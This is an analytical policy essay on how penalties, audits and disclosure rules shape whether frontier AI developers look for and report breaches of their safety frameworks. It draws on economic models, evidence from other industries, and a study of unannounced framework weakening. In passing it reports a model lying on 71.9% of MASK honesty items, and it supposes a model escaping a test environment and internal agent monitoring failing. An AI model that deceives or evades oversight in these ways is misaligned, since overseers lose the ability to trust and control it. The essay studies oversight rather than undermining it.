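Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why a heavy penalty can encourage one safety measure and discourage another. For example, a heavier penalty gives a developer more reason to install a release system that blocks any model without the required approval, because the company saves more on each release it prevents. But the penalty also discourages the developer from searching old release records for models that went out without approval, because the search can expose breaches that would otherwise have stayed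 hidden.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspected wrongdoing and report it. They also count market losses, such as damage to a company's reputation, towards the total sanction, so an AI developer might face a strong deterrent even if the fine is small. But a regulator can reduce only the fine. Customers and plaintiffs may punish a developer that confesses nearly as severely as one that gets caught, and no reduction in a $1 million fine will make up for those losses.

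A company also has to convince its staff that it will investigate breaches. Employees may doubt this because, once a breach has happened, an investigation brings the company mostly expense and embarrassment. Arlen and Kraakman argue that liability can make the promise to investigate believable if the company pays less when it keeps that promise. An engineer thinking of skipping a test would then have more reason to expect consequences.

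### The decision whether to look

Environmental audits raise the same difficulty. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would not otherwise have known about.

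Pfaff and Sanchirico show that an ordinary fine gives firms too little reason to look for problems, even if the expected fine for leaving a known problem alone equals the harm it causes. Suppose a leak causes $9 million of harm, and the regulator would catch 30% of firms that had investigated such a leak but only 15% of those that had not. With a $30 million fine, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $9 million if it leaves the leak alone, but a firm that never looks expects to pay only $4.5 million. Finding and repairing the leak would therefore prevent $9 million of harm but save the firm only $4.5 million in expected fines. An investigation may also turn up problems that cost more to fix than the harm they cause. The firm would sensibly leave those alone, but having investigated, it would be more likely to be fined for them.

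A similar calculation works for an AI developer. Let *q* be the chance that there is a breach to find, *c* the cost of searching, and *B* the developer's private benefit from finding and fixing the problem early. Assume for now that the developer always reports what it finds. If it doesn't look, it expects to lose *qp*(*F* + *L*). If it does look, it pays *c* for certain and, if there is a breach, pays *r* + *L* but gains *B*. Looking pays if

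*q*[*p*(*F* + *L*) + *B* − (*r* + *L*)] > *c*.

In the invented case, suppose *q* is 0.2 and *c* is $1 million. If the developer must report publicly, looking is worthwhile only if *B* exceeds $49.9 million. If it reports confidentially, at a cost of $4 million, *B* has to exceed only $3.9 million. The table adds two cases in which the developer can hide what it finds.

| What happens after the developer finds a breach | Expected cost of the breach once found | Private benefit needed to make looking pay |
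|---|---|---|
| It hides the breach, and the search leaves no trace | $5.1 million | More than $5 million |
| It hides the breach, but the search doubles the chance of discovery to 20% | $10.2 million | More than $10.1 million |
| It reports publicly and pays no fine | $50 million | More than $49.9 million |
| It reports confidentially | $4 million | More than $3.9 million |

The size of *B* depends on the breach. If the developer promised to monitor its internal AI agents and the monitoring has stopped working, finding out early could prevent an expensive accident. If staff filed a report two weeks late, there may be nothing left to fix, and *B* could be close to zero. A developer may therefore search hard for dangerous faults but make little effort to check whether it followed its own procedures. That would be reasonable if the procedures were pointless, but *B* includes only the developer's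 own savings. An early repair that prevented a cyberattack could be worth far more to the public than to the developer.

A large fine for hidden breaches can lead developers to report what they find, but it gives them more reason to look only if it also covers breaches they never noticed. If it does, a fine of $450 million makes the expected loss from an unnoticed breach equal to the loss from reporting one publicly, and looking pays once *B* exceeds $5 million. Reserving the large fine for deliberate concealment seems fairer, but a developer that never looks would then still expect to lose only $5.1 million on any breach it has. It would report a breach if it found one, but it would need the same $49.9 million benefit to go looking.

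Pfaff and Sanchirico would make ignorance more expensive. Ideally, a regulator would charge higher fines to firms that hadn't investigated, but it usually can't observe how hard they tried. It can see how it caught them, though. In their example, the regulator finds revealing documents in 70% of the cases where it catches a firm that had investigated, and in only 20% of the others. It could therefore charge less when it finds such documents and much more when it doesn't. With fines of one and a third times the harm and eight times the harm respectively, both kinds of firm would expect to pay exactly the harm they caused. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but its totals work only with one and a third.)

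Under such a rule, an internal memo about a breach would reduce the penalty. In a case like California's suit against OpenAI, the same memo could help the state prove what the company knew. It makes sense to punish a company more severely for ignoring a danger it understood, but doing so also rewards a company for failing to understand the danger.

### When a duty to disclose discourages learning

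A company has less to lose by running a test if it can keep a bad result to itself. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses this point to compare mandatory and voluntary disclosure. In the model, each firm decides whether to pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Under mandatory disclosure, it must publish whatever it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one.

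Mandatory disclosure gives customers better information about what firms know than voluntary disclosure does, but it leads firms to learn less about their products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. The two rules are equivalent if firms must compensate customers for all the harm their products cause, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk. This result is of limited help with catastrophic risks, because a developer may not have enough money to compensate everyone an AI-assisted attack would injure.

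The case for voluntary disclosure in this model is that when more firms test their products, more of them discover and announce that the product is safer than people feared, and customers who had stayed away can buy it. With frontier AI, the public has a greater need to hear about dangers. Many reassuring announcements would not make up for concealing one dangerous model. But a developer that privately discovers a fault may repair it, making the public safer without any announcement. A duty to disclose is therefore more likely to backfire where developers would otherwise have quietly found and fixed problems than where they would have found them and carried on.

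### When others treat silence as bad news

A developer that says nothing about its compliance may still arouse suspicion. In an earlier economic model by Sanford Grossman, this suspicion forces every firm to reveal the quality of its products. The best of the silent firms speaks up so that it isn't confused with the others, then the next best does the same, until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. But Grossman assumed that every firm knew how good its product was, whereas Polinsky and Shavell assume that some firms haven't checked, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

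Silence about breaches becomes more damaging to a developer as internal checks become more common, because it is more likely to mean the developer has a breach. Suppose 20% of developers have a breach, and those that look and find none announce it while the rest say nothing. If half of all developers look, a silent developer has a 33% chance of having a breach. If 90% look, the chance rises to 71%, and if everyone looks, it is 100%.

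In the original example, the developer would prefer to report publicly only if suspicion cost it almost the full $50 million. Suspicion is unlikely to cost that much while many silent developers are innocent. But it also gives a developer with a good record a reason to look for breaches, because the developer can then announce a clean result.

An auditor could make it harder for a developer to stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm has no information about its risks, because the firm could hide it. An auditor can more easily certify that a firm has searched for that information. If an auditor confirmed that a developer had checked all its release records, the developer could no longer claim that it hadn't looked, and customers would want to know what it had found.

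### Leaks, accidents and repeated audits

In practice, the chance of discovery rises with the number of people who know about a breach, though the model so far has held it fixed. Suppose each employee who knows has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, on top of the original 10% risk. With 20 such employees, the total chance of discovery is about 68%, and hiding the breach costs about $34.5 million, compared with $4 million for a confidential report. A public report becomes cheaper than hiding only once 75 employees know.

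At least 200 people inside Anthropic read its unredacted Risk Reports, so anything in them should be hard to conceal if each employee decides independently whether to speak up. That assumption is too optimistic, because shared ownership or fear of dismissal could keep all of them silent at once.

The threat of leaks can also affect what a developer tries to learn. If employees leak only the results of internal investigations, managers have a reason to investigate less or tell fewer people. Leaks about a failure to investigate have the opposite effect, because they make it riskier not to investigate. A whistleblower channel would therefore encourage testing more if it accepted reports of skipped tests as well as reports of bad results.

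Some breaches will be discovered whatever the developer does. A company that is attacked may notice, and a model that causes injuries will attract investigators. If discovery is certain, hiding the breach costs $51 million, while reporting it costs $50 million because the fine is waived. The incentive to report is much stronger if people react worse to a cover-up than to the breach itself. For example, if a cover-up would double the other losses to $100 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding costs $50.5 million on average, slightly more than a public report. Breaches that harm nobody at the time, such as skipping a test on a model that turns out to be safe, are the least likely to be discovered, so society depends most on self-reports or audits to learn of them.

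The chance that a hidden breach comes out also grows over time. If it is 10% each year, it reaches 41% over five years, and hiding the breach costs about $21 million. This figure ignores the value of delay, which may matter a great deal to a company trying to raise money next month. A chief executive who expects to leave within a year might also care little about the later risk.

If a developer expects many audits, admitting small breaches gives outsiders more reason to believe its clean reports. That credibility could help it a lot when something more serious goes wrong. But an admission can also invite closer scrutiny, and in New York and Illinois it could expose the developer to the higher maximum penalty for any later violation. Much also depends on whether the regulator keeps its promises. Arlen notes that under the traditional American rules, companies could not be sure that monitoring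 and cooperation would reduce their fines substantially. If a regulator promises leniency and then punishes the first developer to confess, other developers will probably not report their own breaches.

### When checking makes developers more candid

An audit can make it riskier to hide a breach, but whether it encourages a developer to look for one depends on where the auditor gets the evidence. Suppose an auditor reads only the company's own investigation reports and has a 40% chance of discovering a breach that the developer found and hid, while a breach the developer never found has a 10% chance of coming out. Without a confidential way to report, the developer would hide what it found, at an expected cost of $20.4 million, so it would look only if *B* exceeded $20.3 million. Without the audit, and with a search that left no trace, it would look if *B* exceeded $5 million, so this audit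 gives the developer a reason to investigate less.

Suppose the auditor searches the original test logs and release records, and has a 40% chance of finding any breach, whether or not the developer has looked. Staying ignorant no longer protects the developer. If reporting a breach confidentially costs $4 million, looking costs the developer $1.8 million on average, including the search, while not looking costs about $4.1 million. The developer would look even if it gained nothing from fixing the problem early.

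If the developer can report only publicly, it would still save money by hiding a breach, even under this better audit. Hiding would cost $20.4 million on average, well below the $50 million cost of reporting. But the audit would raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 40%. A fine of $75 million for hidden breaches would then be enough to make public reporting pay, down from $450 million.

Checking makes a developer more candid when auditors can find breaches without relying on the developer's own investigations, and when the developer would lose less by reporting a breach, including through lost business and lawsuits, than it expects to lose by hiding it. If reporting is the better option but auditors depend on the developer's investigations, the developer will report what it happens to find but may avoid looking. If auditors can find breaches independently but the developer would still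 lose more by reporting, it may look for faults it wants to fix and keep quiet about them.

Developers could report more of their own breaches without becoming more candid. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may disclose lesser harms to distract the regulator from worse ones. A developer could earn a reputation for openness by reporting a series of late documents while saying nothing about a safeguard that failed. An auditor can guard against this by searching the original records and comparing the breaches the developer reported with those it didn't.

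The state could also require developers to look for breaches. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms learn about their products, it should make them disclose everything, because disclosure could no longer discourage learning. Real rules cover only part of what a firm might investigate. American bicycle manufacturers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A safety framework can serve a similar purpose, since an auditor can check whether the developer ran every test it promised. But an AI developer largely chooses its own tests, rather than having a regulator set them.

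## What other industries show about punishment and reporting

Economic models can predict whether a penalty will encourage a company to report its breaches, but not how strong the effect will be. American companies, pilots and nurses have reported their own failures for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to them. These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors because they mostly compare people or companies that chose to report with those that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

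### Candour about financial controls

Company financial reporting is the closest parallel to a developer's public statements about its framework. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires public companies' managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. They must disclose any material weakness, a flaw that could plausibly let a serious error into the accounts. Investors and their lawyers can read these disclosures as easily as the regulator can.

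A company that reports no weaknesses may have none, may not have noticed them or may be hiding them. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, ruled out the first explanation by studying companies that later had to correct (restate) their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while they were publishing the faulty accounts, and the proportion fell over time. Larger companies and those that needed more outside capital were less likely to acknowledge them. This is not encouraging for frontier AI, where the leading developers are large and need enormous amounts of capital. However, some of the companies that didn't acknowledge weaknesses may have failed to notice them rather than hidden them.

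Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, investigated whether companies that had reported material weaknesses before restating their accounts fared better once the errors came out. According to the American Accounting Association, of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged weaknesses only later.

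Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies, their managers or their auditors were more likely to suffer penalties if the company had failed to report its weaknesses. Class-action lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely at companies that had reported them. Sanctions by the Securities and Exchange Commission followed the same pattern, though the evidence was weaker. The researchers suggest that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. OpenAI was in a similar position over GPT-5.3-Codex, when its critics drew much of their evidence from its own system card.

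These results do not establish that candour was a mistake, for two reasons. First, the companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse ones, which would have attracted more lawsuits anyway. Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. Second, the study covers only companies that had to restate their accounts, so it leaves out any that reported a weakness, fixed it and never needed a restatement. Those companies may have gained the most from being open. The results therefore show how candid companies fared after a restatement, not the average effect of candour.

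Research on bribery has a similar problem. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) criticises a study that compared penalties for companies that had and had not confessed to bribing foreign officials. The post argues that concluding from such a comparison that confession brings no benefit is like concluding that hospitals are dangerous because people who go to them die more often than people who don't. Another study, which controlled for the size of the bribe and the company's market value, found slightly lower penalties for companies that confessed, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

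Neither study of financial controls directly tests whether the lawsuits caused the decline in reporting. Still, managers had little reason to volunteer bad news if they saw candid companies fare no better, and perhaps worse, than silent ones.

### Confessing to the environmental regulator

The evidence from environmental law is more encouraging, perhaps because the regulator offers companies a definite benefit for reporting their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives the penalty if a facility finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution.

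The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm or may have put people in imminent danger. It also excludes violations that a facility finds through legally required monitoring or auditing. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to file reports on toxic chemicals, and others had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or had not installed pollution controls.

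Short and Toffel (2008, *Coerced Confessions*) studied what led facilities to use the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently faced enforcement or if they received immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the economic models, since a recent inspection makes discovery seem more likely and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing. But regulators also tend to inspect places where they expect trouble, so some of these facilities may have disclosed more because they had more violations.

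The violations that companies self-report may also be the less important ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, suggest that companies do not report significant violations under the Audit Policy because its terms are unfavorable to them.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether the facilities that confessed behaved better afterwards. They compared 688 of these facilities with more than 19,000 that had not confessed. They matched each one that had confessed with facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed both groups for up to five years and measured performance by counting "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions from events outside normal operations, such as a ruptured tank.

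The table gives the results from this 2008 draft. Each figure is the change among facilities that disclosed, compared with similar facilities that did not.

| Outcome | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accidental releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Odds of any accidental release in a year | 43% lower | 45% lower | No clear change |
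| Number of inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No clear change |
| Odds of any inspection in a year | 26% lower | 22% lower | No clear change |

Facilities that had previously averaged 1.7 releases a year had about 0.35 fewer releases a year, a substantial improvement. The evidence for a difference between facilities with good and bad records is weaker, because the estimated 7% fall at those with bad records had a wide margin of error. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that facilities that reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators were right to relax their scrutiny.

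Even with careful matching, the study can't show that disclosing violations made facilities safer. A new manager might have decided to clean up a plant and disclosed its old violations as part of the effort, in which case the plant would have improved without the Audit Policy. Disclosure would still be a useful sign of a well-run plant for a regulator deciding which plants to trust, but persuading reluctant managers to disclose might not make their plants safer.

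Companies also couldn't be sure that reporting their own violations would earn them any trust. EPA never promised fewer inspections, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a facility that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere. A former agency lawyer said EPA tended to treat disclosures as a red flag. Inspections fell on average, but a manager might reasonably have expected them to increase.

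Other research suggests the kind of pressure matters. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes a later study of companies that had promised to audit themselves. Surveillance by regulators made them more likely to comply with the law, but overt threats made them less likely. Too much leniency also causes problems. The sweeping immunity that Guerrero and Innes linked to more pollution also led to more government inspections.

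Encouraging disclosure may even be counterproductive when companies must first pay to find out whether they are complying. In laboratory experiments with such a cost, the economist James Murphy found that policies that prompted many disclosures led to worse environmental quality. More violations led to sanctions, but the government uncovered fewer of them itself. A regulator that judged its success by the number of disclosures could easily miss the environmental harm.

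### Pilots who report to NASA

Aviation separates the agency that receives reports from the one that punishes people. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that parts of the aviation system were not sharing information. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that power, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes NASA's role as that of a third party.

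A pilot who accidentally flies into restricted airspace can report it to NASA. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way and brings a case, the pilot can use proof of the report to avoid a suspension or fine. But the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, as the law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains.

NASA lists further limits on the waiver. The violation must be inadvertent, the FAA must not have found the person guilty of another one in the previous five years, and the report must arrive within 10 days of the violation. AOPA says the 10 days can also run from when the person became aware of the violation, or should have. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the person's name.

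A large number of reports would show that people use the system, but not that flying has become safer. The number could rise because there were more flights, more mistakes or more trust in NASA. Stricter FAA enforcement could also increase reporting by making pilots more afraid of punishment, since AOPA says they often file a report to obtain the waiver. Several people may also report the same event, while other events go unreported, so the total is a poor estimate of how often something happens.

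Individual reports can still be useful. If ten crews describe the same confusing runway sign, the airport can replace it without knowing how many others misread it. It is harder to show that the whole system reduces accidents. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by the US government's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring the system's overall effectiveness, almost thirty years after it began. Having one body receive reports and another enforce the rules is sensible, and aviation shows that the arrangement can last for decades, but the number of reports cannot show how much the separation contributes.

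### When more reports mean better safety

Counting reports can be misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, compared medication errors in eight nursing units in American hospitals. Better-led units had higher rates of detected errors. She argued that nurses in these units felt freer to discuss mistakes, so more mistakes came to light. The study could not rule out other explanations because it covered only eight units and could not count errors that everyone missed or concealed, but later evidence from workplace injuries points the same way.

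Unlike Edmondson, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) had a second record of the same events. They compared the injuries in the official logs of 38 contractors on a large construction project with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate, where workers thought managers gave safety a low priority, left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate.

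If two companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor climate would record 19 and the one with the good climate would record 53. Even if the second company cut its injuries to 50, it would still record about 26 and look more dangerous than the first. A regulator that punished companies for high recorded injury counts would be punishing the safer one and giving both a reason to record fewer injuries.

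The number of reported breaches depends on how many occur, what share the developer notices and what share of those it reports. If a developer reduces its breaches by a third, notices twice the share it did before and reports the same share of those it notices, its reports will increase by a third. Only evidence from outside those reports, such as the original test logs, could distinguish this improvement from a real decline in safety.

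Publicity about wrongdoing can also encourage employees to speak up. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. After a release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The effect was larger when the release received news coverage, mentioned the whistleblowing programme or described misconduct that a whistleblower had reported, and in counties where employees had stronger legal protection.

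The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. This is better evidence than a rise in tips alone, although injury figures can be unreliable too, as the construction study showed. Managers who read the same press release may have become more cautious about what they wrote down. The study measures what employees told the regulator, so it doesn't show whether their companies became more candid.

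### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Enforcement seems to increase reporting when people receive a clear benefit for coming forward, as factories and pilots do. In finance, where companies that admitted their weaknesses suffered at least as much as those that stayed silent, the share admitting them fell. The environmental studies, which have the best design, give some reason to think that a regulator can inspect companies and still persuade them to report their breaches. But they don't show that companies will report the breaches that matter most.

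AI developers seem more like the companies in the financial studies, because their admissions are often public and their investors have a lot at stake. A developer that reported confidentially to a regulator would be more like a factory under the Audit Policy. But news coverage could make a developer's staff more willing to contact a regulator while making its managers less willing. The public might then hear more about breaches even if the developer had not become more open.

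It would also be harder to keep reports anonymous. There are so many pilots that removing a name and a few details is usually enough. But there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a report that a model had escaped from a particular kind of test environment might identify the company to anyone in the industry. With so few developers, a regulator would probably want to watch all of them closely, so it couldn't easily reward an honest one with fewer inspections. It also wouldn't have a long compliance record to show which developers were reliable.

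The small numbers will also make any reporting policy hard to evaluate. If 12 developers each had one known breach a year, a policy that reduced breaches by 20% would lower the total from 12 to between 9 and 10. Chance alone could easily change the total by three or four. Toffel and Short could detect an effect of that size because they had hundreds of disclosers and thousands of comparable facilities.

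Serious AI incidents are rarer still, and both the Audit Policy and the aviation waiver largely exclude serious harm. The evidence on leniency therefore comes mainly from smaller failures. It may be a good guide to whether a developer would admit to a late evaluation, but a much weaker guide to whether it would admit that its model had helped someone build a weapon. Even smaller breaches might not qualify for leniency. If Illinois copied EPA's exclusion for legally required audits, a developer there could earn leniency only by finding and reporting a breach before its annual audit uncovered it.

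The other industries also had rules written by outsiders. A factory manager who exceeds a pollution limit can report the violation, hide it or buy better equipment, but cannot raise the limit. A developer that keeps missing a deadline in its own framework can extend the deadline, so a fall in reported breaches might only mean that it has made its rules easier to follow.

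## How developers write and revise the rules they are checked against

A developer that expects someone to check its framework can follow its rules more carefully or write rules that are easier to satisfy. Rewriting the rules is usually easier, because developers choose most of their own wording and California lets them weaken it without permission as long as they publish and justify the change.

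### Ways to make a commitment harder to break

A developer can make a commitment harder to check by changing a few words. Google DeepMind's framework used to say that its safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). According to Zhu, the September 2025 version says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". An auditor could have checked the old promise by asking for the red-team results and the updated safety case, but DeepMind can now keep its promise by deciding that no update is necessary.

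Removing a number from a framework has a similar effect. Until June 2026, xAI's framework required a lying rate below 50% on MASK, the honesty test on which Grok Code Fast 1 had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI then replaced the limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Because xAI doesn't state the margin, nobody outside the company can check whether a model's score falls within it.

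Developers also make their promises depend on what their rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does less good if a rival already offers the same dangerous ability. But an auditor would then have to judge the rival's safeguards too, usually from public documents, and two developers could each cite the other as a reason for doing less.

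A developer can change its rules without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label. Most differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed its framework from covering models that match or exceed the frontier to covering only those that exceed it, so two people with different copies of "version 1.1" could disagree about which models it covered.

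Developers disclose other changes openly. Meta states in its 2026 changelog that it changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu studied how often developers tell readers what they have changed. He collected 43 files containing the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with nine companion documents and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision. Three known versions were unavailable. He then traced twelve revisions by seven developers, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

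Zhu classified each commitment in a revision as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, he counted it as weakened. He treated a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding the wording is, how much the developer discloses, or what must follow from a result.

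For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn. The change was announced if the reader would know that this commitment had moved in this direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general type without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. If *A*, *P* and *S* are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, then

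strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*).

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework made 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (58/86) under the strict measure, which includes partially announced changes, and 31% (27/86) under the lenient measure, which excludes them.

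A system built on Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Claude then repeated all of the coding three times without seeing the earlier codes, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any run's code differed from his. Fresh copies of the model coded those entries again, and Zhu resolved the remaining differences.

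Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced.

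### How much change goes unannounced

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates come from the other eight.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Weakened, excluding additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 93% |
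| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 73% |

Developers did not announce 64% of material changes on the strict reading (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient reading. For about a third of changes, they pointed readers to the right area but did not identify the change. The rates fall to 49% and 20% if each section of a framework counts once, because a section counts as announced if any of its changes was announced.

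Lists omitted changes somewhat less often than prose did, at 61% against 70%, but with eight revisions the difference could easily be chance. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, omits far less. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its changelog and version history alone would have omitted two of them on the strict reading.

Most worryingly, Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions weakened the commitments, removed them or moved them elsewhere, and that 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

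The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings fall to 230 of 480 material changes, or 48%. This method is fairer to Meta, which added 57 commitments, but it gives a new promise to publish something the same weight as a dropped promise to stop.

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the area of a change about as often when they had weakened a rule as when they had strengthened one, but they were less likely to say that they had weakened it. The strict gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but there were only 54 strengthenings to compare, including two in OpenAI's revision.

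The study's main limitation, which Zhu acknowledges, is that no human coded the changes independently of him. He wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disputes. The other coders were all Claude models, which may share blind spots, and one of the frameworks they assessed belongs to Anthropic, which develops Claude. Zhu's re-examination lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate therefore seems fairly reliable, while the lenient rate depends heavily on where the coder sets the threshold.

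Zhu also has no comparable figure for other industries, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high. Leaving a change out of the changelog doesn't prove that a developer meant to hide it, because the person writing the changelog may have thought the change too small to mention.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision changed more than any other Zhu traced. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became as capable as another model that needed stronger security, and to resume only once that security was in place. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

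Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can already make that argument and it has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies when the race is close and its rivals cannot make that argument.

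Anthropic had been widening its exception for competitors for years. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

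Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
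- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also considered defining the later safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, which would have improved its compliance record by weakening the framework.

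Williams and Freund report another justification for loosening the rule. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. A looser rule could make the company's risk assessments more candid, but it also gives the company less reason to act on them. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they still prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

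In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change in advance was better than breaking the promise later. But he argues that people relied on the old commitments, which Anthropic employees had described to outsiders as binding, and that readers should trust the new ones less. This seems right even if Anthropic's reasons are all sound, because Anthropic could cite them again to justify changing the commitments in a future version.

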